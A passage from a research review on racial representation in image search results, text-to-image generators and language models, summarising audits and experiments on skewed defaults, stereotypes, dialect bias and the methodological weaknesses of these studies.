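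The participants' initial estimates were quite accurate, with an R² of 0.72 against official statistics, so they had good reason not to rely on eight pictures. Vlasceanu and Amodio tested professions that people know less about. In their experiments, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, 130, 137 and 128 people saw fake Google results for these professions. Those who saw more gender-balanced pages were more likely to think of the profession as female, and their hypothetical hiring choices changed too.

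Metaxa and colleagues varied the race as well as the gender of the people shown, and asked participants both how they felt about a field and whom they expected to find in it. According to Gleason and colleagues' summary, the mix of people on the page affected participants' interest in an occupation, how inclusive they thought it was, and whether they expected to feel valued in it. Reactions also depended on participants' own race and gender, so an average over all viewers may hide a stronger effect on people whose group is missing from the page.

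### Politicians

The clearest estimate for race comes from Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*. They first audited gender by searching Google for pictures of members of 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries. Women's average share of the results was 29.2% for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers, close to the worldwide average of 26.7% for women in parliament.

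Despite that match on average, Google showed too few women for 20 chambers, including the US Senate, and too many for 21. The researchers didn't audit race, because governments rarely publish the race of legislators and labelling it from photographs raises ethical problems. It therefore remains unclear whether Google shows too few non-white politicians.

The experiments used imitation Google pages of politicians. Some pages were balanced, while on others women or non-white people were outnumbered nine to one. Participants had to look at a page for at least 20 seconds before estimating each group's share of the legislature.

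In an experiment on race with 781 Americans, people who saw a page with few non-white politicians estimated the non-white share of the House of Representatives to be 10.6 percentage points lower than people who saw a balanced page did. The gap was 12.5 points when the page also showed few women. An experiment on gender with 304 Americans and 303 Britons had a similar result.

These gaps are between people who saw an extreme page and people who saw a balanced one, and balanced pages can mislead too. About 26% of House members weren't white at the time, and people who saw the balanced page slightly overestimated that share, so their error accounts for part of the 10.6-point gap. This gives some support to the mirror theorist's claim that equal numbers would conceal who sits in a parliament, although the extreme page distorted estimates more.

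The effect was also much larger than in Kay and colleagues' experiment. Cutting the non-white share of the page from half to about a tenth, a difference of 40 points, moved estimates by more than a quarter of that amount, compared with 7% for jobs. This may be because a page of House members looks like direct evidence about the House, while a few pictures of nurses are weak evidence about nurses in general. But the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

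Rohrbach and colleagues also argue that these mistaken estimates make people think minority candidates are less likely to win and that their own voices matter less. The evidence for this is weaker because the researchers could assign pages at random but not beliefs, so some other difference between participants may explain why low estimates went with pessimism about candidates. Republicans' estimates shifted in much the same way as other people's, but they showed no sign of feeling less heard.

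### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured beliefs right after participants viewed a single page, so they can't show whether the change lasts into the next day. The best evidence on this comes from research on gender. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had a nationally representative sample google either pictures or written descriptions of occupations. Those who looked for pictures ended up with more biased beliefs about gender, and the bias was still measurable three days later, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

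No similar follow-up seems to exist for race. Kay and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure could have a larger effect than one page of results. They draw on cultivation theory, which holds that years of watching television shape people's beliefs about the world. Viewers also learn about jobs and politicians from the news and from people they know, which might correct a false impression or reinforce it. To measure the effect of repeated exposure, researchers would have to change the search results people see over weeks or months and compare their beliefs with those of people whose results stayed the same.

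## How image generators depict racial groups

An image search can only return existing pictures, while an image generator makes up a new person for every request. A request for "a lawyer" doesn't specify skin colour, hair or facial features, but the picture has to show them all.

### How a prompt steers the picture

A text encoder, in many systems a version of CLIP, first turns the prompt into embeddings. The model then removes noise over a few dozen steps. At each step it makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it. The difference between them indicates which changes would make the picture fit the prompt better, and the system exaggerates that difference:

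prediction used = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The number w is called the guidance scale. At 1, the system uses only the prediction made with the prompt. The resulting pictures often match the request poorly, so developers usually set w higher. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 4 for the Chinese model Qwen-Image and 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 in *IMPLICIT-Bench*.

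A higher guidance scale favours pictures that are especially typical of the prompt, which can increase an existing skew. In a simplified example, suppose a model draws two groups equally often in general, but 70% of its lawyers belong to group A and 30% to group B. Raising the scale from 1 to 2 would roughly square those shares, giving 0.49 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum gives about 84% and 16%. A scale of 3 would give about 93% and 7%.

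Real models follow this arithmetic only loosely. The same reasoning suggests that, in theory, guidance strengthens links between a group and a theme but has less effect on the mix of groups a model draws by default. If group A made up 70% of the lawyers a model draws and also 70% of all the people it draws, the word "lawyer" would carry no information about the group, and stronger guidance towards "lawyer" would leave the share at 70%.

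### The dispute over amplification

Several audits have concluded that image generators are more skewed than their training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) argues that much of this apparent amplification comes from comparing prompts with training captions that are worded differently.

They studied gender in 62 occupations, using two early versions of Stable Diffusion. For each occupation they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then looked at training pictures whose captions named the same occupation, and calculated

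amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

In one example, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones. Their share went from 25 to 40 points below an even split, an amplification of 15 percentage points. Amplification averaged 12.57 points across occupations for the older version.

But the captions often mentioned gender, and the prompts never did. Among training pictures of engineers with no gender in the caption, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures. The cause is a reporting bias much like the tendency to leave whiteness unmentioned. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. When Seshadri and colleagues dropped the captions that mentioned gender, average amplification fell to 8.66 points. When they also chose the captions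 closest in wording to the prompts, it fell to 4.35. Amplification almost disappeared when they used the training captions as prompts.

This explains about two thirds of the original gap. The study didn't test race, but captioners also tend to name race when the person isn't white, so a similar correction probably applies to race. The finding is more useful for explaining the skew than for judging the pictures, because people who want a picture of an engineer seldom write like captioners. They will still see a woman in one picture in ten when women appear in one in four of the training pictures.

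An image generator can even show white people less often than its training data does. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) used the prompt "a photo of a person" to generate 10,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version from 2023. Their classifier labelled 47% of the people white and 33% Black. In a sample of 88,714 pictures from LAION-5B, on which the researchers say the model was trained, 63% of the people were white. The model also showed more men than the data did (65%, compared with half). Few web captions read like "a photo of a person", so the comparison has the weakness that Seshadri and colleagues describe.

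### Who appears by default

In early 2026, two commercial generators depicted mostly white people when prompts did not mention race. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model produced 400 pictures per prompt. DeepFace, an automatic classifier, labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's people white, or 96.4% overall. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black and 6 Asian people in GPT's.

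Women made up 94% of the people in Gemini's images and 29% of those in GPT's. GPT's results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with men in 99% of its images of "a human being" but 28% of those of "someone".

The skin tones complicate the finding that 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures were labelled white. Its pictures for "a person" averaged 5.14 on the ten-point Monk scale, close to the middle, yet the classifier, DeepFace, must have labelled at least 335 of those 400 people white, since it labelled only 65 of Gemini's 1,600 people anything else. Balestrio suggests that blush and warm make-up darkened the measured tones. Alternatively, DeepFace may tend to label people with medium skin tones white, which would make the 95.9% somewhat too high. Neither explanation accounts for the near absence of Black people.

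By skin tone alone, the people in these generators' pictures are no lighter than those in image search results. GPT's pictures averaged about 3.6 on the Monk scale and Gemini's about 4.6, while Gleason and colleagues found averages of about 3 for Google and Bing results. The comparison is rough, because people rated the search results by eye, while Balestrio measured colours with software. A search page also shows many people at once, so a user can scroll past the first few, whereas a user may ask a generator for one person at a time. If each picture had a 96.4% chance of showing a white person, someone who requested ten this way would see only white people about 69% of the time.

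Neutral prompts show a model's default, but there is no particular population to compare the results with, so Mucher and colleagues wrote prompts they could match with US census figures. The prompts covered 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, and each model generated 100 pictures per prompt. All three models showed too few Black people, most of all Imagen 4 Fast, where the classifier labelled only 172 of roughly 15,000 people Black. Imagen's share of Black people was below the census share for every prompt where the census share was above 5%. The largest gaps were for places and surnames with a Black share above 40%.

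All three models gave fairly accurate results for surnames closely tied to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, but not for "Charles", a surname with a relatively high Black share in the United States. A model may use a name only when it clearly indicates one origin, and otherwise produce its default. Mucher and colleagues chose prompts for their high shares of each racial group, so these figures don't show how inaccurate the results of an average request would be.

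### Western and Chinese models

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* compares four Western models with four Chinese ones, using 1,000 faces from each for a prompt that asked only for a photorealistic portrait of a person. Among the Chinese models, only Hunyuan showed mostly Asian people, at about 90%. White people made up over 80% of the faces from two of the Western models (Proteus and SANA) and one of the Chinese ones (Kolors), compared with about 11% of the world's population by the paper's estimate.

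Writing the prompt in Chinese increased the share of white people in images from three of the four Chinese models, including Hunyuan. In Kolors, it also cut the share of women from 46% to 0.3%, although the Chinese prompt didn't mention gender.

The paper concludes that a model's region of origin matters much less than which model it is. It compares models using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For race, the divergence between the average Western model and the average Chinese model was 0.023, compared with 0.306 between pairs of Western models and 0.464 between pairs of Chinese ones. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because averaging four very different models evens out their differences. Comparing individual Western models with individual Chinese ones would be fairer. Still, the individual results show no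 consistent regional pattern.

The same audit shows that counting one attribute at a time can miss a group. One version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced 1,000 faces, of which 97.4% were young, 17.2% were female and 13.9% were Black. If these attributes were independent, about 23 of the faces would have been young Black women, but only 6 were. Four of the eight models produced no young Black women, mainly because they produced hardly any Black faces.

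Asking for sad or fearful people also shifted the results towards white, middle-aged men, so an audit that uses only neutral expressions would miss this effect.

### Crime, wealth and stigma

Most of these models show white people by default, but some words produce images of other groups. AlDahoul and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions and eight other descriptions. White people were the largest group for "winner", "beautiful" and "intelligent", and for 21 of the 25 professions in their main analysis. Most of the cleaners, security guards and janitors were Black, as were most of the people shown for "criminal" and "poor". Middle Eastern people were the largest group for "terrorist", and none of the 10,000 pictures for that word showed a white person.

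Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in an earlier audit of a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion. According to AlDahoul and colleagues, the audit showed that the model associated attractiveness with white people, thugs with Black people, and terrorists with brown men with beards. In LAION-400M, images with crime words in their captions disproportionately show the latter two groups, so the training data is a plausible but unproven source.

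Describing a person's income in a prompt has a similar effect on skin tone. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) used prompts that named 210 occupations and varied only in how they described the person's income. Across more than 2,500 portraits from three models, high-income prompts consistently produced lighter-skinned faces. The shift was larger in GPT-5 Image-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image than in Grok-2 Image, and adding constraints to the prompts reduced it only modestly.

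Varying the income within an occupation is a strong design, because a difference between surgeons and cleaners could reflect who holds those jobs. The skin tone measurements are less certain, because GPT-5 mini made the ratings and a rich person's portrait may also have brighter lighting, which can make skin look lighter. Mucher and colleagues found no statistically significant link between an occupation's typical earnings and lighter skin among the Black people that Flux Schnell drew. The results don't contradict each other, since a model could respond to the words "high income" without having learned what each job pays.

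In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan used three versions of Stable Diffusion to generate images of 93 stigmatised identities, including illnesses, disabilities, religions, drug use and several racial groups. They generated 50 images per identity with each version and measured skin lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Average lightness fell from 66.5 in version 1.5 to 57.5 in Stable Diffusion XL, which the researchers interpret as a growing association between stigma and darker skin.

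Their comparison pictures weaken that interpretation, because most of the darkening seems to affect everyone the model draws. For a prompt that mentioned no stigma, lightness fell almost as much, from 66.8 to 58.3. In Stable Diffusion XL, people with stigmatised identities were on average less than one point darker than people without one, and in the version between the two they were slightly lighter.

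A few identities stood out. In Stable Diffusion XL, the prompt for a working-class or poor person gave an average lightness of 38.1, about 20 points darker than the neutral prompt. This is only one prompt, but the result agrees with the findings on income and on "poor". Pictures of Black people became much darker between the last two versions, with average lightness falling from 45.9 to 32.7, while the overall average hardly changed. The newer model therefore seems to produce a narrower range of appearances for Black people.

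### When users ask for something else

A user who dislikes the default can name a group in the prompt, but this doesn't always work. Dai and colleagues took stereotypes that people had written for earlier tests of language models and turned them into sets of three prompts. One set contains prompts for "a person", "a Black person" and "a White person" sprinting on a track. They kept 1,831 sets in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype when the prompt didn't specify the attribute. About a quarter of these concern race.

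When all three of Qwen-Image's pictures for an open prompt showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotypical version succeeded 97% of the time. Requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time, and another 31% of the pictures they produced still showed the stereotype. When none of the three pictures had shown the stereotype, both kinds of request succeeded about 38% of the time. The gap between the two success rates was therefore larger when the model defaulted more strongly to the stereotype. However, these figures combine race with gender, profession and other attributes.

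Image generators can also have trouble depicting couples of different races. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife but failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife. Image generators also have a version of the "white couples" problem in search. When Dai and colleagues asked four models for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom, without mentioning race, all four drew a white couple.

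### Homogenisation and its effect on viewers

Even when a model depicts the requested group, it may draw nearly the same person each time. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL depicted nearly all Middle Eastern men as bearded and brown-skinned, in traditional clothes. They connect this with what Edward Said called Orientalism, the Western habit of portraying Eastern peoples as simple and all alike.

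Mucher and colleagues tried to separate similar faces from similar pictures by using two kinds of embedding, one for the face and one for the whole image. The homogeneity gap was largest for Black people in all three models, reaching 0.110 for faces in Flux Schnell. In two of the models, pictures of Asian people resembled each other more as whole images than as faces, which points to repeated styling or composition. The problem also affects white people, whose faces had a larger gap (0.107) than Asian faces (0.065) in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

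The software used to measure similarity may account for part of the result for Black faces. Balestrio notes that, in US government tests, face recognition programs mistook one person for another far more often in some demographic groups than in others. If a program has trouble telling Black faces apart, it will rate them as similar even when they vary as much as other faces do. A test with human raters could settle this.

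Generated images can also show too little variation in skin tone. Wilson and colleagues measured how much each image's skin tone differed from the average for its prompt, on a scale where people may not notice differences below about 5. For prompts naming a racial or ethnic group, the average difference fell from 7.2 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 5.0 in Stable Diffusion XL. For the neutral prompt, it fell further, from 8.0 to 4.8. The newer model produced less varied skin tones overall, and naming a racial group no longer reduced the variation further.

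AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether such pictures affect people. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned participants to see either inclusive or non-inclusive sets of generated faces. The inclusive faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases, and the non-inclusive ones increased them. The experiments on search pages similarly found that the mix of people shown shifted viewers' beliefs.

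Telling participants that the pictures were AI-generated made no detectable difference, so labels may do little to prevent the effect, though a small benefit could have gone undetected. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* points out that people also see generated pictures in advertisements, in presentations and on social media, so the effect could reach many people who never use a generator.

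### Whether newer models do better

Newer models draw more convincing pictures, but there is little sign that they represent racial groups better. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran the same prompts for 20 occupations through four generations of Stable Diffusion. The white share rose with each one:

| Version | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56.7% | 18.0% |
| 2.1 | 57.1% | 16.1% |
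| XL | 60.7% | 13.3% |
| 3 Medium | 62.0% | 15.2% |

The study was mainly about gender and included no statistical test for race. With 2,000 pictures per version, chance alone would rarely produce a rise of 5.3 points, but the rise could also come from the classifier responding differently to each version's style. The share of men changed differently, rising from 77% in version 1.5 to 81% in XL and then falling to 70% in 3 Medium.

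Wilson and colleagues' results suggest a trade-off between making skin tones less light on average and keeping them varied. Stable Diffusion XL produced darker skin on average than earlier versions, but the spread of skin lightness across its pictures shrank by about a quarter. An audit that measured only the average would miss this loss of variety.

Newer models don't clearly stereotype less than older ones. In tests by Dai and colleagues, GPT Image 2 followed instructions best but also produced the strongest stereotypes, averaging 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.22 for the older Stable Diffusion 3. Following a prompt closely doesn't prevent stereotypes when the prompt doesn't specify race. The researchers chose prompts that had led Qwen-Image to produce stereotyped images, so the scores don't show how often any model stereotypes in response to ordinary requests.

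Making an image generator faster can also make its images less representative of the population. *BiasIG* compares Stable Diffusion XL with three faster models made from it by distillation, in which developers train a model to reach a similar result in fewer steps. The original scored 89.3 out of 100 for how closely the people shown match population figures, and the faster models scored between 85.8 and 87.8. The scores combine race with sex and age.

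### Whether scarce data can explain the pattern

Luo and colleagues used *BiasIG*, a collection of 47,040 prompts, to distinguish two causes of bias in eight models released between 2022 and 2024. They argue that a model trained on too few pictures of a group should show that group too rarely whatever the prompt, while one that has learned a stereotype should show the group too rarely for favourable words and too often for unfavourable ones.

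Luo and colleagues compared pairs of words such as "rich" and "poor". A score above 50 means that a model's errors for the two words tend to go in opposite directions, and a score below 50 means that they tend to go in the same direction. All eight models scored between 62 and 66. PixArt-Σ had learned from much less data than the rest and matched population figures worst, yet its score of 64.9 was typical. Luo and colleagues conclude that scarcity of data alone can't explain the pattern and that the models learned stereotypes from associations in their data.

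The test probably misses some stereotypes. Suppose white people should make up 20% of both rich and poor people, and a model shows them as 90% of the rich and 60% of the poor. The model links whiteness with wealth, but both errors go in the same direction, so the test counts them as a sign of scarcity. Because the test overstates scarcity in such cases, the argument against scarcity is stronger. However, the score also covers sex and age, and Luo and colleagues inferred the cause from the models' outputs without examining the training data. Guidance could also have strengthened the associations.

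Luo and colleagues also tested three debiasing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The best, which uses a language model to rewrite prompts, raised the population-match score from 86.6 to 93.4. The other two reached 92.3 and 89.2. They describe the methods' effect as limited in one place and call the best improvement, 7.8%, substantial in another.

The gains are larger than they look because the score can't fall below 50. It is based on the cosine similarity between two lists of population shares, and shares can't be negative. The best method closed about half of the remaining distance to a perfect score. But all three methods left the stereotype score above 50, between 56 and 58. They improved the overall mix of people more than they weakened the link between groups and favourable or unfavourable words.

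Changing one attribute in a prompt can also change another in the images. In one of the faster models, women made up 51% of tennis players when the prompt did not mention race, but 22% when it specified South Asian players. A method that adds racial terms to prompts could therefore worsen the gender balance.

AlDahoul and colleagues had more success by changing the model itself. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL separately for each combination of six racial groups and two genders, using pictures of 21 professions. Their system picks one of these 12 versions at random for each request. It showed the groups in nearly equal numbers for "a photo of a person", and greatly reduced the differences between them for words it had not been trained on, such as "criminal" and "intelligent". But they had chosen equal shares as their target, and a user who wants a realistic picture of a profession would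 need a different target.

### Why audits disagree

Three audits of Stable Diffusion XL found very different shares of white people:

| Audit | Request | White share |
|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and colleagues | "a photo of a person" | 47% |
| Gupta and Brown | 20 occupations | 61% |
| Luo and colleagues | "an attractive person" | 95% |

The requests probably account for much of this difference, since "attractive" is itself associated with whiteness. But the audits also used classifiers whose categories differed. The classifier Luo and colleagues used had no category for Latino or Middle Eastern people, so it had to assign anyone who might fit one of those groups to another category, perhaps often "white".

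People also find it hardest to agree on which faces are Latino, Indian or Middle Eastern. In a test for *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, 19 raters identified white, Black and Asian faces correctly 89–97% of the time but often confused faces from these other three groups. Mucher and colleagues used Gemini to classify their pictures and found that it often labeled people "Hispanic" when human reviewers considered them white. The same set of faces could therefore look almost entirely white in one audit and fairly mixed in another. This problem affects findings about Black people less.

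Similar pictures can also get opposite verdicts depending on the benchmark. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* scored pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E for gender balance, with 5 points for equal numbers of men and women. The average was 3.2, well short of equality, but the paper describes this as close to reality because the actual share of women among physicians, 37%, would score about 3.7.

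Model names can also cause confusion, since "Stable Diffusion" covers versions with different defaults, and companies often update commercial models. A service may also rewrite the prompt before the model receives it, so an audit would measure the combined effect of the rewriting and the model. Balestrio suspects that Gemini depicts women more often than men because of a deliberate attempt to correct an earlier skew towards men, but outsiders can't confirm this. Testing through a developer interface, as Balestrio did, may also produce different results from the app that most people use.

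Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of Dai and colleagues' open prompts, mostly ones about race, religion and professions. Its stereotype score of 3.16, the lowest of the four models, covers only the pictures it returned, and the missing ones might have raised or lowered it.

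## How language models describe racial groups

Language models rarely insult a racial group when someone asks about it directly. In a widely used test, the Bias Benchmark for QA, a model reads a description of two people from different groups and answers a question such as which of them didn't work hard enough to keep a job. When the description doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell. GPT-4 gave that answer 98% of the time in tests by Bai, Wang and colleagues (*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, 2025).

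Auditors use matched tests to study how a model treats people when only a name or a dialect hints at their race, because direct questions show little about this. They give the model two versions of the same text with one cue changed and compare its answers. Any consistent difference must come from the cue, but not necessarily from race, since a name or a dialect can also suggest someone's age, religion or social class.

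### The same text with a different name

People increasingly use language models to label text for research, content moderation and the screening of job applicants. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave similar labelling tasks to 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, and collected more than 4 million yes-or-no judgments.

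Törnberg chose 40 first names for each of five groups and inserted them into 211 short introductions. After the name, one of them continues: "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models then answered 39 questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or likely to be a good hire. For each question,

gap = share of "yes" answers with a minority name − share of "yes" answers with a white name

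The table gives some of the average gaps for Black and Asian names. The last column shows the number of models in which the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Names | Judgment | Average gap (percentage points) | Models with a gap in that direction | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 of 19 | 7 |
| Black | Hireable | +3.1 | 19 | 0 |
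| Black | Gossipy | +1.9 | 18 | 2 |
| Black | Sociable | +1.7 | 16 | 1 |
| Black | Aggressive | +1.2 | 18 | 1 |
| Asian | Intelligent | +4.3 | 17 | 4 |
| Asian | Sociable | −4.0 | 18 | 1 |
| Asian | Confident | −3.6 | 18 | 3 |
| Asian | A leader | −3.2 | 17 | 2 |
| Asian | Self-disciplined | −3.1 | 19 | 1 |

Most of these gaps are small. Across all four minority groups, the gap was statistically significant in only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group, or about 4%. The models' agreement on the direction of the gaps is more notable, because if each model were equally likely to lean either way, at least 18 of the 19 would agree on a given question only about once in 13,000 times.

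But the 19 models' results are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same names and sentences and probably trained on much the same web pages. A quirk in the list of names could skew all the results in the same direction. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older person as much as a Black one, although the white list also has a few old-fashioned names, such as Peggy and Willard. Törnberg also picked names that an embedding model placed close to phrases such as "Black American community", so more ambiguous names would probably have less effect.

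Törnberg compares the results for Asian names to the "bamboo ceiling", a term for the barriers that keep Asian Americans out of leadership despite a reputation for ability. The comparison fits only partly. Models also rated people with Arab and Hispanic names as more intelligent than people with white names, by 3.8 and 3.6 points, so most of the 4.3-point gap between Asian and white names isn't specific to Asian names. The lower ratings for self-discipline contradict the stereotype of Asian Americans as hard-working. Eighteen of the 19 models also rated people with Arab names as less angry, the opposite of a familiar stereotype.

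Every model rated applicants with Black and Arab names as more hireable than those with white names, by an average of 7.6 points for Arab names. In earlier field experiments, by contrast, human employers called back fewer applicants with minority names. Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected when training their models against this well-known form of discrimination. That is plausible, but a general correction for hiring discrimination should also have helped applicants with Hispanic names, who gained no advantage (−0.1 points on average).

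### The same meaning in another dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared how language models respond to texts with the same meaning in Standard American English and in African American Language (AAL), also called African American English or African American Vernacular English. According to a summary by Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), the models drew more negative conclusions about the writers of AAL, matched them with less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in criminal cases. Hofmann and colleagues call this bias covert because features of the dialect trigger it without any mention of race.

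Törnberg's second experiment shows that the problem persisted in early 2026. Törnberg wrote 15 pairs of introductions and 20 pairs of frustrated or confrontational messages, each with one version in standard English and one in AAL. All 19 models were less likely to say that the AAL version had a professional tone, by 77.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 68.8 points for sounding educated, 30.5 for being hireable and 17.9 for being intelligent. Models were also 9.1 points more likely to call the AAL messages toxic.

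Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the worst results. It described the tone as professional in 93.7% of its answers about the standard English introductions and none of those about the AAL versions. It associated the writers with prison in 22% of its answers about the AAL versions and never in those about the standard English ones.

A Black name made the average model slightly more likely to call someone hireable, while AAL made it much less likely. Törnberg suggests that this is because developers have mostly corrected the bias that people look for, and an auditor can spot a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" more easily than discrimination by dialect.

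The largest gap, on professionalism, is also the easiest to defend, because many employers regard AAL as informal and a model's answer about professional tone may only reflect that convention. Törnberg objects that nothing about AAL's grammar makes it less professional. On this view, the convention is a prejudice, and a model shouldn't present it as a fact about the text. Even if the defence holds for professionalism, it doesn't cover intelligence, prison or drug use, since both versions of the text gave the same information about the writer.

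Törnberg didn't include another nonstandard dialect, such as one spoken mainly by white Southerners, so it is unclear whether the models reacted to race or to nonstandard English in general. Some of the gap may reflect assumptions about class and schooling. The distinction matters for explaining the bias, but a lower score would affect a Black applicant in much the same way whatever its cause.

In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci and colleagues repeated the dialect test on a small scale, with 15 pairs of sentences and three models. They asked each model to choose three adjectives for the writer of each sentence from a short list. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for 3 of the standard English writers and 10 of the AAL writers, and "intelligent" for 14 of the standard English writers and 7 of the AAL writers. When it had to choose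 between software engineer and janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 AAL writers but split the standard English writers almost evenly. Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini chose "intelligent" for nearly all the writers, and its job choices differed little or not at all between the dialects.

Some of these pairs are poor matches. One only changes "figuring" to "figurin", which could represent the speech of many white Americans. Another adds "as hell" to the AAL version, so a model might be reacting to the swearing. With only 15 pairs, a few flaws can affect the result.

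Outside the United States, *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, a Dutch street slang that mixes words from several languages. All seven tended to pair Straattaal words with names common among people with a migration background, and standard Dutch words with other names. The effect was strongest in larger and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. However, the pairings may partly reflect accurate knowledge of who uses Straattaal, and associating a name with slang is much less damaging than associating that name with prison.

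### Word association tests

Bai and colleagues wanted a test for models whose embeddings outsiders can't inspect. Their Word Association Test gives a model a shuffled list of words and tells it to write one of two group labels after each. For race and pleasantness, the score is

score = share of the words labelled "black" that are negative + share of the words labelled "white" that are positive − 1

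If a model labels six negative and two positive words "black", and two negative and six positive words "white", its score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. A model that ignores the words' meanings will score about 0, and the maximum is 1. In one run, GPT-4 scored 1 by labelling all eight positive words "white" and all eight negative words "black".

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found bias on 19, all except the two involving Asian and Hispanic names. The bias was strongest for race, especially in linking "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons. Larger models tended to show more bias than smaller ones.

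Part of the effect may arise because "black" also means gloomy, as in "a black mood". African names, which don't have this second meaning, produced less bias. The links with guilt and weapons are harder to explain this way. As with WEAT, a high score shows a consistent association but not necessarily a strong one, because a model that always picks the more likely label can score 1 even if its preference is slight.

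*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted a psychological association test and found a biased pattern in some models but not others. According to the paper, neutral-looking answers do not prove that a model has no bias.

### Measuring effort instead of answers

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) counted the tokens that reasoning models generate before answering, to measure how much work each answer takes. Human association tests compare response times instead. Lee and Lai told a model, for instance, to classify European American names as pleasant and African American names as unpleasant, or the other way round, and then gave it one name at a time. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2026, but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

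Across ten tests, OpenAI's o3-mini used an average of about 53% more reasoning tokens when the instruction went against the usual association than when it followed it. On two of the three race tests, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B also used more tokens when the instruction went against the stereotype. On the third, only o3-mini and Qwen clearly did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens on all three race tests when the instruction followed the stereotype.

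Almost all refusals came from the race tests. Of o3-mini's refusals, 85% were of the counter-stereotypical pairing, while 84% of Claude's were of the stereotypical one. Lee and Lai worry that o3-mini's training suppresses content that challenges stereotypes. But both pairings insult someone, and o3-mini may have been refusing to label European American names "unpleasant", as the counter-stereotypical pairing requires.

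The extra tokens are a real difference in processing, but their meaning is unclear. The same pattern appeared for flowers and insects, so a model may write more when an instruction is odd. Lee and Lai read the reasoning where they could and found that its content didn't explain the difference. A user who sees only the final answer would notice this kind of bias only as a slower or more expensive response.

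### Stories

All of these tests restrict the model to a few possible answers, but a model writing a story can invent a whole person. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI-testing company Giskard, used generated stories to look for associations without deciding in advance which ones to expect.

For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune and colleagues gave 23 models prompts that specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion or region of origin, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages. Each model wrote 2,844 stories per language, for a total of about 650,000 across all models, and three other models extracted the characters' age, job, income and other attributes. The researchers then calculated the lift, which is one plus the relative change defined earlier.

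If 2% of all characters and 6% of Jewish characters worked in finance, the lift would be 3. The team kept the 1,580 statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. They asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate whether these associations reinforced harmful stereotypes, and counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

Of the associations, 15% met that standard, and every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful ones. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance. In English, models portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models tested included recent ones that answer nearly every question correctly on the Bias Benchmark for QA, where one version of Claude Opus scores 99.7%.

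About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two languages, so a test in English alone would miss many of them. Models also tended to produce more harmful associations about groups that are protected minorities where the language is spoken. The raters may also have missed some harmful associations, since they all lived in one country and 90% were white.

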